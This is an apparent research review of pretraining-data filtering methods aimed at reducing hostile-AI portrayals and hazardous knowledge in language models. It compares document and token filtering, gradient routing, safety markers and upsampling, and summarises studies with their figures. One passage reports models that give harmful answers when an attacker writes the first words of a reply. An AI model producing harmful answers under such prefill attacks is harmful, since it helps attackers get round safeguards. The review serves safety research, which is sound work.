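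C4 also dropped any page containing the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in computer code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a web corpus by the AI company Hugging Face, tested several of C4's rules by training small models on the filtered text. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of tokens and brought a small gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a later corpus of PDFs and reports that the bracket rule had removed many pages containing code. This was one reason Hugging Face avoided similar rules for PDFs. They would probably have done more damage there, because one bracket could remove a manual of several hundred pages.

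### A keyword search followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword search only to decide which documents needed a closer look. They were looking for knowledge related to biological weapons, but the same design could work for AI. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 specialist papers, then refined these into a list of 6,178. In a test set of papers, rewritten papers and web pages, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

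Any document with at least two listed terms goes to ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts 8,192 tokens. A program cuts longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers chose this very low threshold because it removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. The classifier stage takes little computation because fewer than one document in ten reaches it. Running the whole filtering process on all the training data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

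| Rule | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed terms | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Two listed terms, then any chunk above 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Two listed terms, then any chunk above 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier cleared 47% of the midtraining documents that the word list had caught. At 0.5, it cleared 78%. At either threshold, the any-chunk rule makes long documents more likely to be removed, because they have more chunks that could be flagged. Choosing a threshold by the share of all documents removed doesn't correct for this, because most documents are short.

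A fragment can also cause the removal of a document short enough to fit in one chunk, where the any-chunk rule makes no difference. The classifier removed two such documents: a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, and a report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of the virus. Another removed document contains three unrelated translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and they did not measure precision on the training data.

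They did measure how each combination of filters affected the trained models. The first score below is the average of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, where lower is better. The second is the average of four general benchmarks.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biothreat tests | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 29.9% | 55.5% |
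| Word list | Word list and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 31.0% | 56.2% |

When pretraining used only the word list, adding the classifier in midtraining raised the biothreat score by only half a point. The general average rose by 2.4 points, but about 70% of that rise came from one benchmark, which asks for the last word of a passage. The average on the other three was 58.3% with the word list alone, 59.2% with the classifier added, and 59.0% for the unfiltered model. Each setting had only one model, so differences this small could be noise.

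The large drop in biothreat knowledge is more convincing, and it lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This is good evidence for filtering texts that are wholly about the target, but much weaker evidence about fragments such as the novel's single robot scene. Most of the removed midtraining documents came from web pages and a collection of scientific papers. The texts in that collection average only about 370 tokens, and a paper on virology is usually about virology throughout.

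To keep the amount of scientific text steady in midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that the classifier rejected with others that the word list had caught but the classifier had cleared. A filter for hostile AI that did the same would add extra copies of texts with harmless robots. Because this would combine filtering with upsampling, a comparison with the original corpus could not separate the two effects.

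### How much of the text is in long documents

The pretraining corpus in this experiment had 410 million documents and about 500 billion tokens, an average of about 1,220 tokens per document. At least 85% of the documents must therefore have 8,192 tokens or fewer, because otherwise the average would be higher. When a document fits in one chunk, the usual rules for combining chunk scores all give the same result.

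That average doesn't show how much of the text is in the long documents. If 1% of the documents averaged 20,000 tokens, they would hold 16% of all tokens. O'Brien and colleagues don't give this breakdown.

The closest available figures come from a different kind of collection, *finepdfs-edu-32*, which is one user's repackaging of educational PDFs from the Hugging Face corpus. About 12% of its 18.2 million documents have more than 8,192 tokens. The published length bands imply that these documents hold between 52% and 81% of the collection's 90.8 billion tokens. The share is probably much lower for ordinary web pages. But a filter could work well on 88% of the documents in a corpus like this one and still mishandle more than half of the text.

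### Scoring a sample of the document

Filters for educational quality often save computation by scoring only part of a long text. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by selecting educational pages from its web corpus. It had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a small classifier on most of the grades. It then kept every page the classifier scored at 3 or more, which reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

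divonysus, in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, asked what happens to pages that are too long for it. Hugging Face replied that the program truncates them. The beginning of a long page therefore decides whether all of it stays, which is a reasonable economy if the first screen shows that the page is a chemistry lesson.

PDFs are often long, so when Hugging Face built its PDF corpus, its classifier scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document and, if the document had more than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well. Hugging Face used the higher score. This is the any-chunk rule with two chunks, except that a high score keeps a document instead of removing it, so the rule favours long PDFs.

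*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the lab Essential AI, labels 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, such as subject, document type and reasoning depth. For speed, its classifier processes only part of any document over 30,000 characters: the first 10,000 characters, a random 10,000 from the middle and the last 10,000. Essential AI shortened the classifier's training examples in the same way, so the classifier was trained on incomplete texts too.

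These samples would treat the novel and the thread very differently. The table assumes four characters per token and places the AI passages at random.

| Sampling method | Share of the novel read | Chance of reading any of the robot scene | Share of the thread read | Chance of reading at least one AI post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's two ends | 4% | 4% | 20% | 68% |
| Essential-Web's three pieces | 7.5% | 11% | 37.5% | 91% |

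Three pieces would therefore usually show that the thread mentions AI, but would miss the novel's robot about nine times in ten.

Essential-Web allows an optional second label in each category. If someone used the same scheme for portrayals of AI, the thread could be labelled both "favourable" and "unfavourable", but there would be no room for a third label for the joke, and the labels wouldn't show which posts they described. Essential AI publishes the labels with the documents and lets users choose their own filters, so two developers could set different rules without paying to score the corpus again. However, neither could recover a passage that the classifier had skipped.

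### Judging every page, or failing a text for one fault

A pipeline can also score every part of a document and average the results. Hugging Face did this by page to identify the language of its PDFs, after excluding tables and pages full of symbols. In tests on five languages, this worked slightly better than averaging at the document level and needed much less memory. Averaging suits language identification because most documents use one language throughout, whereas AI may appear in only a single scene.

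Hugging Face tried a much stricter rule for the quality of extracted text. One prompt told a language model to give 0 to any extract containing garbled characters, even if 90% of it was readable. A classifier trained on these grades removed 64% of the data at a cut-off of 2.5 out of 3. The cut-off also excluded extracts with only minor formatting faults, so the rule about garbled characters doesn't explain all of the removals. Models trained on the remaining data did only about as well as models trained without the filter.

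### Removing lines, pages and single items

Some cleaning steps remove single lines instead of whole documents. C4's makers deleted lines that mentioned JavaScript, lines with cookie notices and lines that didn't end in a full stop or similar punctuation. When Hugging Face tested C4's rules separately, the punctuation rule gave the largest gain on the HellaSwag benchmark, but it removed about 30% of all tokens.

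Hugging Face replaced C4's punctuation rule with one for whole documents, which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in sentence-ending punctuation. This rule removed 10% of tokens, or about 22% together with two similar rules on repeated lines and very short lines. A model trained on text filtered with all three rules did better than one trained on text filtered with C4's punctuation rule.

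Deleting the smallest unit therefore doesn't always waste the least text. A rule that deletes individual lines can strip headings and list items from a good page, while a rule based on the share of such lines keeps that page whole and drops pages that are mostly menus. For AI text, the two kinds of rule serve different purposes. Deleting documents with an AI share of at least 20% would keep the whole novel, including the robot scene, while deleting passages would remove only that scene.

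Pipelines for PDFs can also remove individual lines or pages. Hugging Face removed headers and footers by looking for lines that recur at the top or bottom of many pages. For about 0.1% of pages, which were blank or contained only pictures, its text-recognition model generated fluent paragraphs that weren't on the page. These paragraphs always began with "The", so a program could flag suspicious pages with little compute. A second model then checked the images of the flagged pages and dropped only those it confirmed were blank or pictorial. Both steps left the rest of the document in place.

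Email addresses are easier still, because a program can tell exactly where one starts and stops. For the public version of its web corpus, Hugging Face anonymised email and IP addresses inside documents instead of deleting the documents. A passage about AI has no fixed form, so someone first has to mark where example passages begin and end.

*SWEb* (2024), a corpus of Scandinavian web pages, used human labels to train a program that selects the lines of main content on each page. Twelve annotators marked these lines in a tool that displayed each page beside its text. They first labelled 100 pages together as a test set, then 400 to train the first version of the program, and then further batches of 300 to 500, retraining and testing after each one. When a new batch brought no improvement, they looked for the examples where the previous version's predictions had differed most from the labels,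 and discussed how to label them. A similar tool could record which lines are about AI, though that task would probably be harder, because a website's menu is usually easier to separate from its article than a description of a robot is from the rest of a harbour scene.

Deleting passages can leave gaps in a text. If a program deleted only the lines that contain "robot", the novel would still describe an attack on a dock worker, but the attacker would be unidentified. If it deleted the whole scene, later chapters would refer to an attack that is no longer in the book. Loss masking avoids these gaps because the scene stays in the text.

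The table compares the rules. Its last column is an inference from how each rule works, not a measured error rate.

| Pipeline | Unit scored | Aggregation rule | Unit removed | Likely error on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Full text | One decisive term, or an entity word and a threatening word anywhere | Document | Deletes books and threads for scattered words |
| C4's list of obscene words | Full text | One listed word | Page | Deletes a long page for one quotation or ordinary use |
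| O'Brien and colleagues, word list only | Full text | Two listed terms anywhere | Document | Deletes long texts for passing mentions |
| O'Brien and colleagues, with classifier | Full text, then chunks | Two listed terms, then any chunk above 0.0105 | Document | More chunks bring more false alarms |
| FineWeb-Edu | Beginning of the page | One score of at least 3 | Document | Ignores everything after the beginning |
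| Educational PDFs | First and last 2,048 tokens | Higher of two scores | Document | Ignores the middle, and one good end saves the whole text |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Three pieces of up to 10,000 characters | One label for the combined sample, with an optional second | None until a user filters | Misses most isolated scenes |
| FineWeb's punctuation rule | Lines | Share of lines ending in punctuation | Document | A short faulty passage has little effect |
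| C4's punctuation rule | Line | None | Line | Breaks up lists and other useful text |
| FineWeb's email and IP rule | Address | None | Address | Little effect on the surrounding text |

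## What training experiments show about filtering documents or tokens

Deleting the fishing-town novel from a training corpus removes 3,000 tokens about a robot and 97,000 unrelated tokens, or about 32 unrelated tokens for each one about AI. The ratio is 39 to 1 for the motor-repair thread and 9 to 1 for the hospital article. Keeping the novel preserves all the unrelated text, but the model learns from the whole robot scene. Deleting only that scene avoids both problems but leaves a gap in the story.

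A developer can also leave the scene in place and mask the loss on it, or replace each of its tokens with a placeholder.

| Treatment of the novel | AI tokens the model learns to predict | Other tokens lost | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the document | 3,000 | 0 | The whole text |
| Delete the document | 0 | 97,000 | Nothing |
| Delete the scene | 0 | 0 | A text with an unmarked gap |
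| Mask the loss on the scene | 0 | 0 | The whole text |
| Replace the scene with placeholders | 0 | 0 | A text with a marked gap |

A model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally contained a French phrase. Their own experiment is the most direct comparison so far between filtering documents and filtering tokens, though it concerns medicine rather than AI.

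### Labelling medical text token by token

Rathi and Radford wanted models that knew little medicine but still knew biology and everything else. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They counted content as medical if it was clinically useful, which included symptoms, treatments, drugs and viruses but not psychology, public health or childcare.

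To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford first needed examples with every token marked as medical or not. They got these from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as medical information. The researchers took a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, used language models to describe its features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600.

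A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above the mean. The label then spread to any neighbouring token with some activation on a medical feature, and from there to that token's neighbours. This step labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because a word like "virus" might belong to medicine or computer security depending on what comes before and after it. Running this classifier over the corpus takes a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

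They then filtered the flagged tokens in two ways, loss masking and removal. Removal replaces each medical token with a special "hidden" token and masks the loss on that too. Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them as context. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

### Comparing filters that have the same effect

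A filter that deletes more text usually suppresses more medical knowledge, so a fair comparison has to match filters on how much medical knowledge they suppress. Rathi and Radford used each type of filter to remove between 3% and 50% of tokens from the training text, trained models with 521 million parameters on the rest, and measured how well the models predicted medical and biology papers. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering.

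The study's best-known figures come from a different comparison, in which each classifier used the threshold that maximised its own F1. For every filtered model, the researchers estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. Both gaps were smaller in smaller models.

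The 7,000-fold difference in compute is probably less certain than the 30-fold difference in model size. In compute-optimal training, where data grows in proportion to model size, compute rises with roughly the square of the number of parameters. The smallest model in the series therefore used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so a factor of 7,000 would come from extending the trend line beyond the smallest model. If so, it is safer to say that the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model one-thirtieth its size.

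The gap between the two kinds of filter was smaller on multiple-choice questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind scored close to chance. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on other subjects.

Token filtering damaged free responses to common health questions much more than document filtering did. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold fall in correct answers compared with the unfiltered model in their main text, but a fall of up to twentyfold in a chart caption, so tenfold is the safer figure to quote.

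Token removal was also the hardest filter to undo. The researchers trained the largest filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. The model with token removal needed almost nine times as much text as the one with document filtering, and the model with loss masking needed about twice as much. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

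### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that has never learned about a subject might behave unpredictably when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

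The researchers suggest that refusing is easy for a model that can separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. They also found that the internal activations of small filtered models distinguished neurology from infectious disease less well than an unfiltered model's did. Removing a subject may therefore leave a model able to recognise the subject as a whole but poor at telling its parts apart.

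### Why the more accurate classifier made the worse filter

Filtering with the document classifier worked less well than filtering with the token classifier, even though the document classifier had a higher F1 on test data (0.941 compared with 0.894). The two scores are not directly comparable, because the document classifier was scored on its agreement with a language model about whether a document was medical, while the token classifier was scored on its agreement with the autoencoder labels for individual tokens.

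The document classifier flagged 18% of documents in the corpus, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A filter that deletes those documents therefore has a token-level precision of 50%. Even if it removed every medical token in the corpus, its token-level F1 would be only 0.67.

Document filtering can't remove all the medical text, because that text is spread widely. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. At least 19% of documents must have stayed in the corpus despite being more than one-tenth medical. Lowering the document threshold would remove more of these documents, but it would also delete even more text about other subjects.

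A high F1 on documents therefore doesn't guarantee a good filter when documents are mixed. A classifier could label the novel, the thread and the article correctly by the librarians' 20% rule and still leave every AI token in all three.

### Labels copied from sentences and documents

Token labels are readily available for few subjects, so Rathi and Radford also tried starting from labels for longer stretches of text. A language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token received the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than those trained on the autoencoder labels. They also made slightly worse filters, and the difference grew with model size.

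A likely explanation for this result is that, although a document's label is wrong for many of its tokens, the errors cancel out over many documents. The word "catheter" occurs mostly in medical texts, while "yesterday" occurs in all kinds, so a classifier that sees enough examples can learn that only "catheter" indicates medical content.

Another test used labels from a weak classifier, built on language models of only 13 million parameters, to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one when both labelled tokens, but consistently worse when both labelled documents. One reason could be that a document provides only one label, while hundreds of tokens provide hundreds, so a document classifier has far fewer chances to average out mistakes.

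Labels still need to be reasonably accurate. When the researchers flipped some of the token classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A low threshold partly compensated for a poor classifier, because it caught nearly all the medical text and a large enough model could learn the other subjects from what was left.

### From medicine to portrayals of AI

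Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could use the same approach to reduce the number of stories about misaligned AI. They "hypothesize" that their results will carry over, but they did not test this, and portrayals of AI differ from medical text in several ways.

Whether a token is medical usually depends on the words around it, but whether it belongs to a hostile depiction of AI can depend on who is acting and why. The language models behind the classifier read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, about a third of the robot scene, so the classifier could miss the robot's introduction. It could not account for the later twist about the remote control.

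Autoencoder labels may be harder to get too, because a feature for robots and a feature for violence would both be active even in a scene where a robot rescues someone from a fight. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that autoencoders for small models may not have suitable features for harder subjects. Their success with sentence labels suggests that people or a large language model could label passages instead, and a small classifier could learn from those labels. However, the averaging that separates "catheter" from "yesterday" may not help much with portrayals, because "robot" occurs in both friendly and hostile passages.

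AI text is also rarer than medical text. Suppose 0.5% of a corpus's tokens are about AI, and a token classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only 31% of the flagged tokens would then be about AI, so the filter would remove about two unrelated tokens for each AI token it caught. That is still far fewer than the 32 removed by deleting the novel.

The choice between masking and removal matters more for a long scene than for scattered medical terms. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 3,000-token scene sometimes fills a whole sequence. With removal, that sequence would contain only "hidden" tokens, and the model would learn nothing from it. With masking, the attack stays in the model's context, and the model can still learn to predict the next page, where the townspeople call the robot a murderer. A classifier has to flag those sentences too, or the model will learn much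 the same portrayal from them.

The refusal results may not transfer to hostile depictions of AI either. Earlier studies of toxic language found that models trained on less of it became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford explain the difference from medicine by noting that a model has already seen the words of a toxic sentence in non-toxic contexts. Hostile depictions of AI resemble toxic language in this respect, since a filtered corpus would still contain many passages about robots and many about attacks.

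The medical tests mostly measured knowledge, whereas the worry about AI stories is that they affect how a model behaves. A model could know nothing about fictional robot uprisings and still behave badly for other reasons. Researchers could settle the question by training matched models, some with document filtering of AI text and others with token filtering, and comparing their behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested only document filtering.

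### Methods that tolerate missed passages

Filtering by token or by document fails on text that the classifier misses. Gradient routing is an alternative that still works to some extent on unlabelled text. During training, each piece of text produces a small adjustment to each of the model's parameters, called a gradient. Gradient routing applies the adjustments from labelled text only to a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part, which should remove most of what the model learned from the labelled text.

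Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced gradient routing and found that it also affects unlabelled text, an effect they call absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activations. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In another test, they tried to remove what a model had learned from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, gradient routing worked better than filtering.

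Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much leaks through when labels are missing. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have trained on all of the unlabelled text. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

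The second experiment by Shilov and colleagues is closer to the problem of the novel. They tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia, using one topic label per article. An article about a chemist or a national park can contain several paragraphs of biology without having "biology" as its main topic, so article-level labels miss some of the biology. They compared their method with two filters, one that deleted biology articles and one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the routed model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Routing needed 5% or 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

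*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, giving each its own removable module. With complete labels, removing the modules worked about as well as filtering. When half of the training data had no label, the filtered model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with modules removed. Removing modules was clearly better than filtering in this case, but a lot of the unwanted knowledge remained.

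For a corpus that includes the novel, these results suggest labelling only clear cases, such as short stories about hostile robots, and leaving mixed documents unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues kept an unlabelled category for uncertain texts like these. If absorption works as it did for biology, training on the robot scene would mostly adjust the part of the network that the short stories had already shaped, and training on the fishing chapters would mostly adjust the rest. Labelling the whole novel "hostile AI" would instead train the part that the developer plans to delete on 97,000 tokens about fishing.

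However, if absorption means that routing "California" also captures "Oregon", routing stories about hostile robots could also capture stories about helpful ones. Deleting the part of the network they were routed to might then remove much of what the model knows about AI of any kind. None of these studies tried to separate two portrayals of the same subject.

### Marking passages instead of removing them

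A developer can also keep every passage and tell the model which ones are unwanted. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using it on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted computer code. For toxic language, they scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict all the text, but the researchers began with the "good" marker whenever they had the model write. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

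Korbak and colleagues also found that markers on individual sentences or lines worked substantially better than one marker per document. They compared markers with a filter that dropped the documents with the worst average sentence scores, which would have kept the novel. Markers generally offered a better balance between clean output and general ability than filtering did, though filtering gave cleaner results on computer code. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the study is more useful as the origin of the idea than as a guide to current models.

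In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split documents into segments of up to about 100 words and put a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each segment instead of before it, so that the model would learn to check its own output as it writes. Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that even perfect passage labels would be enough for filtering. From a set of invented drug facts, they deleted every statement that told a reader which drug to use to cause a given harm, but kept statements of side effects, such as that a certain drug leads to heart failure.

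The model could work out the deleted statements by reversing the ones that remained. It gave harmful answers 31% of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and 43% of the time after further training on harmless data. Deleting the side effects as well brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. With the first filter plus verdicts, the rates were 8% and 2%, and accuracy was 75%. The models were tiny and the facts were simple. Similarly, a model may be able to infer how a hostile AI would behave from stories about hostile people, even if filtering has removed every story about robots.

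A larger experiment on the values of AI assistants also gives some support to marking. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model had harmful documents in its training sequences, but with the loss masked on all their tokens, which amounts to filtering out the documents. Other models trained normally on the harmful documents and on short comments inserted into them, in which an imagined assistant reflected on the text using a written set of values. The researchers also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text.

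Models trained with comments from the start followed those values more closely than the filtered model, chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas about AI and resisted manipulation better. In a smaller version of the experiment, masking the loss on the harmful documents while keeping the comments removed most of the improvement in following the values. Training on the documents themselves seems to have contributed to that improvement, although this result comes from one small model.

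These results don't show that filtering is ineffective. The models with comments had millions of examples of good behaviour that the filtered model lacked, and all the models then had further training in the style of those comments. The classifier that chose the harmful documents was also poor. When a stronger model checked the documents with the highest harm score, it gave the same score to only about 3% of them, so the filter probably masked a lot of harmless text.

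Comments can miss the part of a long document that is about AI, because each document got one comment, placed at a random point and based only on the text before it. If a novel has a robot scene halfway through, there is about a 50% chance that the comment comes too early to mention it.

### Whether filtering pays in larger models

The value of the 97,000 tokens lost with the novel depends on how much other text a developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute, models do best when trained on web text without quality filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. Small models did better when trained on the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did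 best when trained on the unfiltered sample, after many passes through it.

Large enough models even ended up slightly better when the researchers added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about France still has "Paris" in it.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would beat training on data selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. Nobody is yet training at that scale, which is some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. The researchers expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

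Mohri and colleagues' filters select for quality, so the result is weak evidence on whether to remove a subject. It strengthens the case against deleting whole documents, because if large models can learn from scrambled web pages, they can also learn from 97,000 tokens of decent fiction. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for text that teaches the wrong thing, such as repeated claims that the capital of France is Copenhagen. If stories about hostile AI make a model expect to behave that way, they could be harmful for the same reason, and more compute would not fix the problem.

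Filtering out a subject has worked better in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on others. They suggest that a small model predicts a virology paper mostly from general knowledge of language, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model also learns the virology itself. Their two largest sizes had only one run each.

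The pattern matches the one Rathi and Radford found for medicine, but both studies used models far smaller than current frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. If a developer filters by document, those examples would include every robot scene in a novel that is mostly about fishing.

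## Upsampling when only a fragment is about AI

Repeating a whole document also repeats the parts that aren't about AI. If a developer shows a model the fishing-town novel ten times instead of once, the nine extra copies add 900,000 tokens, of which 27,000 are about AI and 873,000 are about a family in a fishing town. Most developers would rather repeat a scene in which a robot saves a dock worker than one in which it attacks him, but the calculation is the same for both.

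Repeating whole documents wastes many tokens across a corpus. Suppose a developer wants to add 5 billion tokens about AI to a corpus of 500 billion. If the repeated documents were 3% about AI, like the novel, the developer would have to add about 167 billion tokens, which would make up a quarter of the enlarged corpus. If they were 10% about AI, like the hospital article, the developer would have to add 50 billion. Repeating only the AI passages would add 5 billion.

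### Four ways to show the robot scene more often

The developer can repeat the whole novel, only the scene, or the scene with some surrounding text. The developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and give the scene's tokens more weight in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The table assumes 1,000 tokens of context on each side of the scene.

| Option | Tokens added | Added tokens about AI | Context | Main distortion |
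|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine more copies of the novel | 900,000 | 27,000 | The whole book | Far more fishing-town fiction |
| Nine more copies of the scene | 27,000 | 27,000 | None | Texts that start and stop mid-story |
| Nine more copies of the scene with context | 45,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 tokens per copy | Abrupt starts and a little more fishing |
| Ten times the weight on the scene | 0 | 0 | The whole book | One very strong correction |

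Repeating the whole novel keeps the story intact, but the model can use little of it. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, the nine extra copies fill about 440 sequences, of which only 18 to 27 contain any of the scene. The twist about the remote control is still in a different sequence from the scene. The repetition also shifts the corpus towards long family sagas, which could affect the model's style and knowledge in ways unrelated to AI.

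Extracting passages adds far less text than copying whole documents, and it lets the developer choose which portrayals of AI to repeat. From the motor-repair thread, a developer can repeat the two posts that praise the chatbot and leave out the two complaints, whereas copying the whole thread would repeat the complaints too. But an extracted scene may refer to the robot only as "it", and thousands of such extracts would teach the model that documents often begin in the middle of something. Repetition also multiplies the classifier's mistakes. At the error rates in the earlier token-filtering example, only 31% of the extracted tokens would be about AI.

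A little context can include the robot's name and the reason it is at the harbour. The developer can also mask the loss on the context to avoid training on the neighbouring pages ten times. Minder and colleagues did something similar late in training in one version of their experiment. They showed the model documents it had already seen, this time computing the loss only on the short comments they had inserted. The comments totalled about 2.7 billion tokens and the documents about 55 billion, so the model processed roughly 20 tokens of context for each token it was trained to predict. For the robot scene, it would process only two tokens of context for every three it was trained to predict.

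Extra weight adds no text at all. If ℓᵢ is the prediction error on token i and wᵢ is its weight, the loss for a batch is

L = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

with w = 10 for tokens in the scene and w = 1 for the rest. In a batch of 4.2 million tokens, the size Tice and colleagues used, the scene's share of the total weight rises from 0.07% to 0.7%.

Giving the scene a tenfold weight has the same effect as including ten copies of it in a single batch. Ten copies spread across training work differently, because the model predicts the scene better after each one and so changes less in response to the next. A tenfold weight applies the full correction ten times in one step. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeating each portion of the data several times in a row was much worse than spacing the repeats out. They did not test weights, but a large weight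 looks like an extreme case of repeating data in a row.

### How much repetition training tolerates

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in a second pass through the corpus was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

R = 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. The models of Tice and colleagues had about 80 training tokens per parameter, which gives between seven and eight passes, if the formula holds for models that large.

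The formula applies to repeating a whole corpus. Developers can repeat a small collection more often if the rest of the training text is fresh. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, such as a little German with a lot of English. The scarce text was still useful after 15 to 20 passes. With a 539-million-parameter model and 50 million tokens of German, results were best when German made up 1.9% of training, and AI passages might make up a similar share.

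Other mixtures tolerated less repetition. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about five showings were best for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Subjects that the models predicted well benefited from more repeats, which would suggest repeating fiction only a few times, because its next word is usually hard to predict. But Chai and Xiong found that repetition did the most harm with predictable text such as code, while a small model trained on books had not got worse after 16 passes. The two studies suggest opposite choices for the novel, so a developer would have to test fiction separately.

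Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied the number of copies. Intermediate numbers of copies did the most damage. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst with about 155 copies of a 4.5-million-token collection. It then performed no better than a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute.

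The most harmful number of copies fell as models grew. If that trend continued to 6.9 billion parameters, the number would be about eight, uncomfortably close to the ten showings of the novel. But a model that size would be 20 times as large as the largest one tested, and repeated AI passages would probably fill much less than 10% of a corpus.

The limit appears to be higher in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could be trained on the target text 64 times before they began to overfit, meaning that they improved on those examples but got worse on similar new text.

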